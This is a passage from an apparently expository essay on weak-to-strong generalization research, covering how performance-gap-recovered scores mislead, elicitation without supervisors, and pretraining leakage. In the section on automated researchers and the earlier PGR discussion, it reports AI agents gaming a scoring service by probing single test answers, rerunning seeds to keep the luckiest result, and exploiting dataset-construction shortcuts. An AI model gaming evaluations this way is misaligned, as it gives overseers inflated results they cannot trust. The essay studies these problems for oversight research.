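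This loss is equivalent to training on a blend of the supervisor's answer and the student's own. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, while the student gives it 0.9, which the loss converts to 1. With α = 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The supervisor's label favoured "no", but the student now trains towards "yes".

The supervisor has more influence early on, because α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This assumes that the correct answers are evenly split, which was true because the researchers had balanced the datasets.

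With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The paper's introduction reports that plain finetuning recovered about half of the gap for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor, which would make the improvement smaller. For smaller students, the loss was slightly worse than plain finetuning. That makes sense, because trusting the student over the supervisor helps only when the student is right more often where they disagree. Relying on the student in this way also raises the question of how much the supervisor still contributes.

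### Replications on open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to measure. The confidence loss beat plain finetuning on 16 of the 21, but two standard tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the difference could be due to chance. EleutherAI estimated that its models were in a size range where the original paper also found little benefit from the confidence loss, so the two results are compatible.

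EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Neither this nor its other modifications consistently helped. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model "knows" about these tasks. If so, where students still fell short of the ceiling, the gap comes from what the ceiling model learned from the correct labels, and no elicitation method could be expected to close it.

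Goel and colleagues' newer replication used supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters, students with 7 to 9 billion, and the confidence loss throughout. The average scores were:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |

The student outperformed its supervisor by 3.3 points out of a possible 7.1, a PGR of 0.46. Students improved more on tasks where their answers initially differed more from the supervisor's. Much of that relationship disappeared after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy, but a modest correlation of −0.35 between similarity and improvement remained. This fits Yao and colleagues' result that a student has to disagree with its supervisor to improve on it.

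### How PGR can mislead

A study may meet both conditions and still have a misleading PGR. The risk is greatest when the denominator, the gap between supervisor and ceiling accuracy, is small. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which its ceiling models got between 7.4% and 12.6% right. If a supervisor scored 5% and the ceiling was 7.4%, one more percentage point of accuracy would add 0.42 to the student's PGR.

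When the supervisor outperforms the ceiling, the denominator of PGR is negative, so a worse student gets a higher score. For example, a supervisor at 82%, a ceiling at 80% and a student at 79% give a PGR of −3/−2 = 1.5, which looks like an excellent result even though the student is the worst of the three. The same paper treats PGR as invalid in such cases, but researchers who compute it automatically across many datasets could easily miss one.

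Averaging over tasks causes further trouble, as this made-up example shows:

| Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 72% | 80% | 0.60 |
| B | 70% | 79% | 85% | 0.60 |
| C | 88% | 85% | 90% | −1.50 |

The same nine scores can produce four different summary figures. The mean PGR is −0.10, which suggests that weak supervision did harm overall. The median is 0.60, which gives no sign of the failure on task C. If the researchers clip negative values to zero before averaging, as though the student had merely failed to improve, the mean is 0.40. If they instead average the accuracies and then compute a single PGR, they get 18/37, or 0.49.

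A paper can choose the most flattering of these summaries, and readers can't recover the failures from it. None of the summaries is wrong in itself, and the median is a sensible way to limit the effect of the huge negative values that small gaps produce. Burns and colleagues report medians but also plot the results for every dataset, including some where the confidence loss made performance worse. EleutherAI mentions that one of its graphs leaves out some extremely low values. In Anthropic's study, the second-best method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but harmed performance on code, which an average could have hidden.

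The ceiling can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, a student scores 75%, and a carelessly trained ceiling model scores 74%. The PGR is 15/14, or 1.07. With better training settings, the ceiling might have reached 85%, which would make the PGR 0.60. Some papers report students that score above their ceilings, including agents in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025). The first thing to check in such cases is how much effort went into training the ceiling model.

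Another explanation is that the supervisor could answer some questions that the ceiling model couldn't. Goel and colleagues propose setting the ceiling at the share of questions that either the ceiling model or the supervisor answers correctly. This raises the ceiling from 86.3% to 89.2% and lowers the same student's PGR from 0.46 to 0.33. Their students correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong.

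They are right that the usual ceiling isn't a true maximum, but their alternative is probably too high. To reach it, a student would have to pick the correct answer every time the two models disagreed. Two models that guessed at random on yes/no questions would have a combined ceiling of 75%. Guessing would also get half of those answers right, so 42.2% is weak evidence that the students learned them from their supervisors.

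Even with a good ceiling, a PGR near 1 holds only for the kind of data tested. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains reward models on one set of preferences and tests them on others. Its best method beat the ceiling by an average of 0.11 points on the preferences used for training. On unfamiliar preferences, it fell 5.45 points short of a strong model trained on correct labels for those preferences. Part of this shortfall comes from the change of domain, because even training on correct labels transfers imperfectly. The fair comparison is with a strong model trained on correct labels from the original domain and tested on the new one.

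A student can also beat its supervisor at something the supervisor never learned to do. In Zhou and colleagues' summarization experiment, most of the large models wrote better summaries than GPT-2 from the start, so only the improvement over their own unguided summaries shows that GPT-2's guidance worked. If a supervisor learned to recognize harmful replies, the student should be compared with it on that task, since a larger model will probably be more fluent regardless of the training.

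The choice of measure can matter even within one task. Yao and colleagues trained models to pick the less harmful of two replies and found that larger models tended to be worse calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well. A student could therefore be more accurate than its supervisor while its confidence is a worse guide to which answers need checking.

Anyone who can query PGR repeatedly can inflate it. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked. Some agents ran the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Agents also worked out correct answers by changing their prediction on a single test question and seeing whether PGR went up. Capping submissions stopped this only when the cap was as low as around ten over hundreds of hours of work. A human team that tries dozens of methods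 on one test set and publishes the best will also inflate PGR somewhat, without meaning to.

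## Is the supervisor the only source of information about the target?

This requirement makes more sense if it covers only information about which behaviour the experimenter wants. Taken literally, it contradicts the idea of elicitation, since the student is supposed to draw on what it learned in pretraining. For example, a large language model may be able to make yes-or-no judgements about whether a film review is favourable, whether its author is a native speaker of English and whether the film is a comedy. The student can already have the ability to make these judgements, but it should learn from the supervisor which one to make.

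### How a weak signal can select a concept

The supervisor doesn't have to be very good to do this, as a short calculation can illustrate. Suppose the student can already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and only has to work out which of the two the supervisor means by "yes". The supervisor is right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent of each other. If "yes" means favourable, each label matches the student's own judgement with probability 0.6. If "yes" means unfavourable, the probability is 0.4. A match therefore multiplies the odds on "favourable" by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a mismatch divides them by 1.5. When "favourable" is the right reading, the average evidence from one label is

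$$0.6\ln 1.5 - 0.4\ln 1.5 = 0.2\ln 1.5 \approx 0.081 \text{ nats,}$$

where a nat is the unit of evidence that goes with natural logarithms. A hundred labels provide about 8.1 nats, or odds of about 3,300 to 1. Labels that are wrong 40% of the time are enough to settle the matter.

It takes more labels to separate concepts that overlap. If the target and a rival concept give different answers on only a share d of the examples, only those examples count, and n labels give odds of about

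$$1.5^{\,0.2\,d\,n}$$

Two unrelated yes/no concepts differ on about half of all examples, so 100 labels give odds of 58 to 1 for the right one. If the concepts differ on a tenth of examples, the same 100 labels give odds of only 2.25 to 1, and the student would need 1,000 labels to reach 3,300 to 1.

How well a student can learn the target from a supervisor's flawed labels depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If a supervisor always misreads sarcasm, its labels fit "what a reader who misses sarcasm would think" better than they fit the target, so more labels would make the student more confident in the wrong concept.

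Large models seem to need little help in finding a familiar task. On seven language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues compared finetuning on correct labels with putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt. For the largest models, five examples were competitive with finetuning on many of the tasks.

### Other ways to learn the target

Since so little information can select a concept, even a small leak from another source may do the supervisor's job. The common sources are these:

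| Source | Example | Would human overseers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A prompt that describes the task | Yes, if they can describe what they want |
| Ground truth in training decisions | Stopping when test accuracy peaks, or keeping the best of several runs | Only for cases they can verify |
| Filtering by known answers | Keeping only the weak model's solutions that match an answer key | Only for cases they can verify |
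| Tests that can be run | Running a program to see whether it works | Yes, where such tests exist |
| Patterns in the dataset | Exactly half of the answers being correct | Usually not |

The last column matters because the experiment represents people overseeing an AI, and people can do more than provide labels. If they could write the same instruction or check the same cases, that information can count as part of the supervision. An experimenter should still report it separately, because otherwise readers will attribute its effect to the small model's labels.

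Instructions can make a large difference. For science questions, the prompt in Burns and colleagues' experiments told the model to answer 1 if the proposed answer was correct and 0 otherwise, which states the target outright. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the effect of an instruction by removing nearly everything else. The experimenters trained a version of OLMo-2, an open language model, on strings of random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. In one condition, an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the random tokens. In the other, the model got the random tokens alone, and its score stayed between 14.5% and 23% throughout. The outcomes differed sharply, although the rewards contained no information about correctness in either condition.

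Ground truth can influence training even when the student never sees a correct label. For example, Burns and colleagues stopped training when test accuracy peaked, which requires knowing the correct answers. An overseer without those answers could stop when the student agrees best with held-out weak labels, but on the language benchmarks this gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping at peak test accuracy. Most of the 15-point gain from stopping early therefore depended on the correct answers.

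Li and Cai help explain why a few correct labels help so much. In their linear setting, no amount of unlabelled data can determine which of several supervisors a student should learn from. But with m supervisors, the choice depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however complex the student's representation is, and correct labels are needed only to estimate these quantities. A researcher choosing among five supervisors or five training runs is in a similar position, and a small validation set with correct answers may be enough to choose well.

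Filtering by known answers is easy to overlook because it resembles data cleaning. Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 solutions to maths problems and gets 400 right. If the researchers keep only the solutions whose final answers match the answer key, the student trains on much better data than a supervisor with 40% accuracy could provide. Keeping only programs that pass tests has the same effect. People don't need to rely on weak judgement for anything that reliable tests cover.

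The confidence loss assumes that half of the answers are "yes", which is a pattern in the dataset. This assumption had little or no effect for most pairs of models, but it improved the results significantly in a few settings. An overseer sorting safe computer commands from malicious ones wouldn't know what proportion were safe, and nearly all of them might be.

Extra training text is different because it may add ability without revealing the target. Burns and colleagues raised PGR in reward modelling by about 10 to 20 points by first training the student on the text of the conversations. The text included both the responses people preferred and those they rejected, without labels, so it shouldn't have revealed their preferences. But humans or stronger models may have written some of it, and the student could have learned from their competence.

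### Training without a supervisor

The most direct way to check whether a supervisor was necessary is to remove it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) did this with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a model labels a dataset by itself and then trains on its own labels. The paper's first author, Jiaxin Wen, is also the first author of the study with nine AI agents.

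ICM looks for a set of labels that make sense together. It gives each set D of labelled examples the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - \text{contradictions}$$

Here x_i is an example, y_i is its label and P is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the label when the other examples are in its prompt. The sum is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest, as when they all follow one rule the model understands, such as "true if the arithmetic is right". Labels would also be easy to predict if they were all "true", so the score subtracts the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "true". The weight α sets the balance between the two parts.

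Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, such as eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the examples labelled so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score by Δ, accept it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where T shrinks as the search goes on. This gives the search a chance to escape from poor early choices.
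5. Continue until the dataset has labels, revisiting some examples along the way, and then finetune the model on the result.

On GSM8K, where the task was to judge whether a proposed solution was correct, Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.0% with ICM and 78.1% with correct labels. On TruthfulQA, the 70-billion-parameter version reached 90.9% with ICM and 92.0% with correct labels. Without examples in the prompt, the same models scored only about 48% on GSM8K and 60% on TruthfulQA. To check whether the models simply tolerated bad labels, Wen and colleagues also tried label sets that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. These worked substantially less well.

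A retest by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, posted on the forum LessWrong, supports the general finding but not all of the details. They had trouble reproducing ICM, whose label accuracy on one dataset rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also found that the TruthfulQA test leaked information from the answer key. Its rule for contradictions required any two answers to a question to get the same label if both were correct or both incorrect. A model that recognized one answer as plainly false could then label the other false answers correctly without knowing anything about them. The 90.9% result is therefore a poor example of learning without ground truth.

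They then tried simpler methods on the same datasets. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of that gap. Examples with random labels still show the model what sort of question it faces and what form the answer should take, even though the labels don't show which answers are right.

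Researchers had seen similar results before ICM. Liu, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, started with randomly labelled examples, had the model label more data, and used its most confident answers as the next round of examples. With this method and eight examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B averaged 63.2 out of 100 on 17 classification tasks, compared with 56.6 using correct labels, 50.3 using random labels and 40.7 using no examples. On GSM8K, the method reached more than 50% when it started from most kinds of faulty worked solutions, but stayed at about 3% when the starting solutions had nothing to do with their questions, so somebody still has to supply relevant examples even without a supervisor.

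A similar control for reinforcement learning replaces the supervisor's rewards with random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward signals, describes a case in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that the problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), only correct rewards brought steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. A control that worked in one study therefore can't be assumed to work in another with a different model or dataset.

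If a student does as well without its supervisor, the experiment can still show that a strong model trained on weak labels outperforms their source, but not that the labels were responsible. Comparisons between training methods also become hard to interpret, because the best-scoring method may just be the one that interferes least with what the student would have done anyway. Somerstep and colleagues require that the pretrained model alone not be enough to reach the target, which would rule these tasks out as trivial.

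Weak supervision may not have to contribute much on some tasks if future models represent truth and helpfulness well enough to find these targets unaided. That would be good news for oversight, but it depends on the model learning the target rather than another concept that fits the data equally well.

### Targets that a model can't guess

Wen and colleagues built a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only the correct choice contained the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. Any language model can easily notice the word "sun", so the model failed because it lacked information about the target.

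It is more worrying when the model has the right instruction and still picks another concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that use labels only from an easier task. When the researchers asked for factual accuracy, all but one type of method produced answers that matched political leaning better. Similarly, when they asked for sexually explicit comments, most methods detected toxic comments about as well or better.

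They also added a character's remark to maths problems, agreeing with a randomly chosen solution. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. A superhuman model might likewise label statements by whether people believe them, which would be hard for people to notice.

Here a weak supervisor would add information about which concept is the target. Factual accuracy and political leaning are unrelated in these data, so by the earlier calculation, 100 labels with 60% accuracy and independent errors would favour the right concept by about 58 to 1. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training, so we don't know whether a student would switch to that concept. The switch would also be harder if politics affected the supervisor's judgement of the facts.

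Ordinary benchmarks and the poem task are useful controls when used together. On the benchmark, ICM or a simpler substitute estimates what the student can do without the supervisor. In the poem task, the supervisor recognizes poems containing "sun" 60% of the time, and the student can learn that these poems are preferred only from the supervisor's labels, provided the prompt doesn't mention it. If the student learns the preference, the training procedure can transmit a target. That result would be weak evidence about harder skills, because spotting a word takes almost no ability, so an experimenter would need the benchmark as well.

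### How much the supervisor adds

PGR doesn't include a no-supervisor baseline. In the worked example, the supervisor scored 60%, the student 74% and the ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 0.70. Suppose that prompting the strong model, with no labels from the supervisor, gives 72%. Then the supervisor accounts for only 2 of the student's 14 points above it. Measured from the baseline, the student closed a quarter of the remaining gap:

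$$\frac{74 - 72}{80 - 72} = 0.25$$

The supervisor added 2 points on top of the prompt, which gives little reason to think the supervisor was needed in this experiment. But the labels and the prompt may convey much the same information, in which case either might have been enough alone. The 2 points therefore don't show that the supervisor would have been useless without the prompt.

If the baseline were 76%, training on the weak labels would have made the strong model worse despite the PGR of 0.70. Burns and colleagues found a similar effect in chess, where some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did when simply prompted with the game so far.

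The baseline should be the best result researchers can get without the supervisor, and a plain prompt may fall far below that. On GSM8K, a plain prompt gave about 48% and ICM gave 77%. An experiment with only the prompt as its baseline could credit the supervisor with up to 29 points the model could have gained by itself. Researchers also need to put comparable effort into the baseline and the training method, because a carefully tuned method will often beat a hastily built baseline.

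Goel and colleagues look instead at the questions on which the supervisor and the ceiling model disagree. They sorted the test questions by which of the two answered correctly, and measured the student's accuracy in each group. The approximate size of each group follows from the average accuracies they report:

| Who answered correctly | Share of questions | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ceiling model | 10% | 71.9% |
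| Only the supervisor | 3% | 42.2% |

When only the ceiling model was right, the student couldn't have got the correct answer by imitating the supervisor, so Goel and colleagues attribute the student's 71.9% accuracy to elicitation. When only the supervisor was right, training on correct labels hadn't enabled the strong model to answer, so they attribute the student's 42.2% accuracy to knowledge the supervisor added. Multiplying each accuracy by the size of its group gives about 7 points of the student's overall accuracy for elicitation and about 1 point for added knowledge.

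The split is a good way to find out whose knowledge the student used, but it doesn't show how the supervisor changed the student's answers. The student scored 75.1% before any training, so it may already have known many of the answers that count as elicitation here. Comparing its answers to the same questions before and after training would measure the supervisor's effect. The small figure for added knowledge is even less certain, because it could come from guessing.

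A supervisor can teach the student new facts without breaking the requirement. Human overseers will sometimes know things that an AI doesn't, such as what they meant by a request, and a model can reasonably learn these facts from them. But the added knowledge does matter for a paper that claims to study elicitation, because learning new facts from a supervisor is ordinary teaching.

### The automated weak-to-strong researchers

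Many of these problems appeared together in the study with nine agents. Wen and colleagues gave each agent, a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings and access to a service that calculated PGR. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about 4 billion. There were three yes/no tasks, each with a second test set that differed from the training data:

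| Task | Training and first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge which chat response is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Judge whether a maths solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025 |
| Judge whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

The two human researchers tried four existing methods on the chat data: training on all the weak labels, training on the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They did best when each started from a different research direction. Otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas, though according to Anthropic they still reached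 almost three times the human result.

Unsupervised elicitation uses no supervisor and got no higher than 0.23 on the chat data, which suggests that the student couldn't easily find the target alone. However, the agents' methods also relied heavily on the student. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that consistently separates the two responses in each pair. The search doesn't reveal which side of the pattern means "better", so the method chooses the side that agrees with most of the supervisor's labels. Even poor labels are enough for this choice between a concept and its opposite. The method also uses the weak labels to decide which examples to emphasize, but a later stage of training uses no labels.

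Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines that estimate with the student's own prediction. Suppose the supervisor picks response A and is right 60% of the time on such pairs, while the student gives B a probability of 90%. The combined odds on B are 9 × 0.4/0.6, or 6 to 1, so the student trains towards a probability of about 86% for B, only slightly below its original 90%.

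Such methods fit the idea of elicitation, since the student is meant to supply the knowledge. Rerunning each method with the weak labels shuffled among the examples could show how much it depends on the supervisor. Comparison with the hand-tuned baselines can't show this, because the agents had far more time to improve their methods than the two researchers did.

Unlimited access to the scoring service also gave the agents information about the target. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this access in effect turned the test set into a validation set, so the PGR of 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on new chat data. Its PGR of 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence because the agents had developed the method on the chat task, although the researchers still allowed its settings to be tuned for mathematics.

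On the mathematics and coding tasks, agents found shortcuts that needed neither the supervisor nor the student's knowledge. They chose the most frequent answer, ran the programs, and exploited how the researchers had built the coding data. Wen and colleagues had collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal the labels. The agents grouped the programs by which model had probably written them, then worked out which groups were more often correct. Ideas that exploited patterns like these also did well on the second test sets, so testing on different problems isn't enough to expose these shortcuts when researchers build both datasets the same way.

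Using the most frequent answer isn't always a shortcut of this kind. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model answered each MATH-500 problem 64 times. Its frequent answers were generally correct and its rare ones mostly wrong. These frequencies came from the model's own attempts, so they reflected its knowledge and would make a fair no-supervisor baseline. The agents instead counted answers that were already in the dataset.

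According to the technical account, the inconclusive trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used the method that weighs the supervisor's labels against the student's preferences, although Anthropic's summary describes the method used as the agents' most effective one. The student's preferences were so faint in this trial that the method lacked its main source of information. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a follow-up on ten problems such as deception, kept a separate benchmark for its final tests.

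## Had the strong model already learned the task in pretraining?

An experiment may be too easy even when weak labels are the student's only guide to the target, because the student's pretraining data may have included good answers to the same task. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. Their GPT-4 models were pretrained on a great deal of writing by people who answer science questions and judge excuses well. To beat a supervisor worse than those people, a student only had to match a level of performance already present in its pretraining data.

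A superhuman AI can't learn a skill from human examples at a level no person has reached. Burns and colleagues expect much of its skill to be latent, meaning that the model acquires it through reinforcement or self-supervised learning, without seeing anyone exercise it. They suspect that latent skills are harder to bring out, so results with today's models may be too optimistic. There is little direct evidence for or against this intuition.

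Elicitation needs a student that already has some ability, so what matters is the kind of help that pretraining gave.

### Three degrees of leakage

In the most serious case, the strong model's pretraining data included the test items. Many benchmarks sit on public websites with their answers, and a large model may have memorized some of them. Memorization raises both the student's score and the ceiling, but it can still distort PGR a good deal. Suppose that without any memorized answers the supervisor would score 60%, the student 68% and the ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 0.40. If the strong model has memorized the answers to 30% of the questions and the supervisor has memorized none, the student's score rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.68 = 77.6% and the ceiling to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 86%. PGR is then 17.6/26, or 0.68.

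Leakage of test items makes PGR unreliable, but doesn't always inflate the score. If training on weak labels suppressed the strong model's memory of those items and only the ceiling model used it, the student would stay at 68% and PGR would fall to 8/26, or 0.31.

In a milder case, the pretraining data included examples of the task but not the benchmark's own questions. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their pretraining data contained, in some form, simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of their benchmarks. Online forums are full of such questions and answers to them. The strong model can't recall the answer to a new question, but it has trained on many good answers to similar ones.

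In the mildest case, pretraining covered only the underlying concepts. The data included text about evaporation and bacteria, and text that shows what people mean by a correct answer, but no examples of anyone judging answers to questions on these subjects. Nearly any useful language model has had at least this much exposure.

Freshly written questions can separate the first two cases. If the model does much worse on them than on published questions of equal difficulty, it was probably relying on memory. Separating a familiar task from familiar concepts is harder, because nobody can search a huge body of text for every rephrasing of a task.

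### What prompting shows about leakage

Prompting indirectly measures how much of the task the model learned in pretraining. If a model does well after a short instruction and a few examples, it already had most of the ability.

Burns and colleagues compared five-example prompts with finetuning on four benchmarks of questions with proposed answers and three of moral judgements. When prompted, only the largest models came close to the results of finetuning on many of these tasks. Most sizes did poorly, whether given no examples or five. They conclude that eliciting what the largest models know about such tasks is relatively straightforward.

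A reader objected in an online discussion of the paper that leakage might explain much of the result. If five examples in a prompt close most of the gap, the strong model hardly needs training on the task, and the supervisor is only drawing out what the model had already learned.

The second half of this objection describes elicitation, which the researchers were hoping for. The first half is more damaging, because ability this easy to reach may be unlike a superhuman model's ability. One reply is that an overseer of superhuman work may not have even five reliably labelled examples. When Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's labels into the prompt instead of correct ones, accuracy fell, so the supervisor's errors still did harm on familiar tasks.

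However, another result supports the objection. For the largest students, prompting with five weakly labelled examples did at least as well as plain finetuning on weak labels. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better still, but that loss works by giving weight to the student's own predictions, which could be accurate because of leakage.

The paper's three kinds of task give mixed evidence of leakage. Students recovered far more of the gap on public benchmarks than on reward modelling, which used OpenAI's private preference data, as one would expect if leakage explained the successes. Burns and colleagues list this difference as an open question. Chess fits the leakage explanation less well, because the GPT-4 models had chess games in their pretraining data, yet students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. I think leakage probably accounts for a good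 part of the results on the seven tasks, but as far as I know nobody has measured how much.

Burns and colleagues conjectured that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, but they didn't test this. Other researchers could test it using pairs of tasks that are equally hard but differ in how familiar they are to the strong model. Suppose the model scores 80% by prompting and 82% by finetuning on a familiar task, and 62% and 76% on an unfamiliar one. Familiarity would then raise the prompting score by 18 points and the finetuning score by only 6. A study that compared the two methods only on familiar tasks would make prompting look much better than it would be on superhuman tasks. The same problem may affect any method that uses prompting internally, as ICM does.

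### Vision models that never saw a label

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment to avoid the problem, using pictures instead of text. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two newer networks trained with DINO, a method that teaches a network to give matching outputs for differently cropped and altered versions of the same picture. The network learns to represent each picture as a long list of numbers, and similar objects tend to get similar lists. DINO uses no category labels, so the network doesn't learn what the objects are called.

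AlexNet labelled 40,000 pictures from the validation set of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The researchers kept each student's network frozen and trained only a linear readout on top of it. For each category, the readout computes a weighted sum of the numbers the network produces for a picture, then predicts the category with the highest sum. They tested each student on 10,000 other pictures from the same set.

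| Student's network | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet. Neither had trained on labels before, and neither could have been prompted to do the task, since they don't take instructions. This shows that a student can outperform its supervisor even when its pretraining included no examples of anyone performing the task. The more capable network gained more points (7.6 against 4.1) but recovered a smaller share of its gap, as larger students did in chess.

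The result is less helpful as a guide to language models. The students had seen no labels, but DINO's developers pretrained them on ImageNet's own training pictures, which people had collected to illustrate these 1,000 categories and which usually show one main object clearly. A network that sorts such pictures by similarity will form groups close to those categories, so pretraining gave the students some human knowledge of the target. A superhuman model may get no such help in finding the distinctions its overseers care about.

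The linear readout may also have made the supervisor's errors harder to copy. In Li and Cai's formula, a linear student filters out errors that its features can't express. The formula is for squared error, so it applies only roughly to this experiment, but the same effect probably occurred here. If AlexNet confused two categories because of a texture that DINO's features barely capture, the readout couldn't reproduce the confusion. Training all of the student's weights would have given it more ways to fit AlexNet's mistakes.

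A linear readout can also miss part of what a network has learned. On a subset of the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues found that readouts trained on correct labels averaged 72%, while full finetuning averaged 82%. The ceilings in the picture experiment may be too low for the same reason, and because 40,000 pictures provide only about 40 per category. But on language tasks, weak-to-strong results with linear readouts followed much the same trends as results with full finetuning, so the method isn't a poor model of training in general.

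We also can't use the image experiment to measure how much leakage inflated the language results. The image and language experiments differ in model type, training method and task difficulty, so a PGR near 50% in both doesn't mean that leakage made no difference. To measure its effect, researchers would have to vary only the leakage.

### Students with no pretraining

Some theoretical work removes pretraining altogether. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed, so training changes only the second. The student has many more units than the supervisor. It starts with no information about the task and learns only from the supervisor's labels, yet it can end up with a smaller error than the supervisor.

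It can do so because such a network learns simple patterns faster than intricate ones. In the limit of a very wide student, its output after training for time t is

$$f_{\text{student}}(x) = \sum_i \left(1 - e^{-\psi_i t}\right) a_i\, e_i(x)$$

Here the e_i are patterns of increasing complexity, a_i is the amount of pattern i in the supervisor's labels, and ψ_i is the speed at which the student learns that pattern. Suppose the target is a simple pattern with speed 1, and the supervisor's errors lie in complex patterns with speed 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99.3% of the simple pattern and only 4.9% of the errors. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the supervisor's labels, errors included, so its gain over the supervisor depends on stopping early.

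Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, work out how large the gain can be. With errors measured as a share of the target's total size,

$$\text{student's error} \ge (\text{supervisor's error})^2$$

A student's error can be no lower than 0.01 if its supervisor's error is 0.10, and no lower than 0.25 if its supervisor's error is 0.50. Medvedev and colleagues had already proved a limit of this kind, which holds even if the features come from pretraining. Oliveira and Paquette find that the student can get within a constant factor of the limit when the patterns in the target are all equally complex. When the target mixes simple and complex patterns, the patterns may need different stopping times, and the gain can be smaller.

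These results depend on strong assumptions. The supervisor learns as well as its size allows from unlimited correct labels, the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and someone chooses a stopping time that suits the target. Oliveira and Paquette also rely on an approximation that their simulations support but they haven't proved for these networks. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* studies students trained with a penalty on large weights, and finds that learning from a weak supervisor can even change the rate at which test error falls.

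*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) trains a student from random weights, so it has to learn its own features. The synthetic data contain easy signals, hard signals and noise. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy signals and has to guess when they are missing. Many examples contain both signals, and the supervisor labels these correctly because of the face. From the same labels, the student can learn that the tail also means "dog". It can then recognize dogs from their tails alone, which its supervisor can't do. This works only if enough examples contain both signals. When data are plentiful, the student can lose the benefit if it trains until it fits every weak label.

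A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without pretraining, and so without leakage. But the students in these proofs have no prior knowledge to elicit. They improve by smoothing out errors or by learning signals that accompany correct labels. An experimenter who removed all leakage and still found a gain would have to rule out both mechanisms before attributing the gain to elicitation. These mechanisms could also explain part of the DINO result.

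### Why pretraining helps

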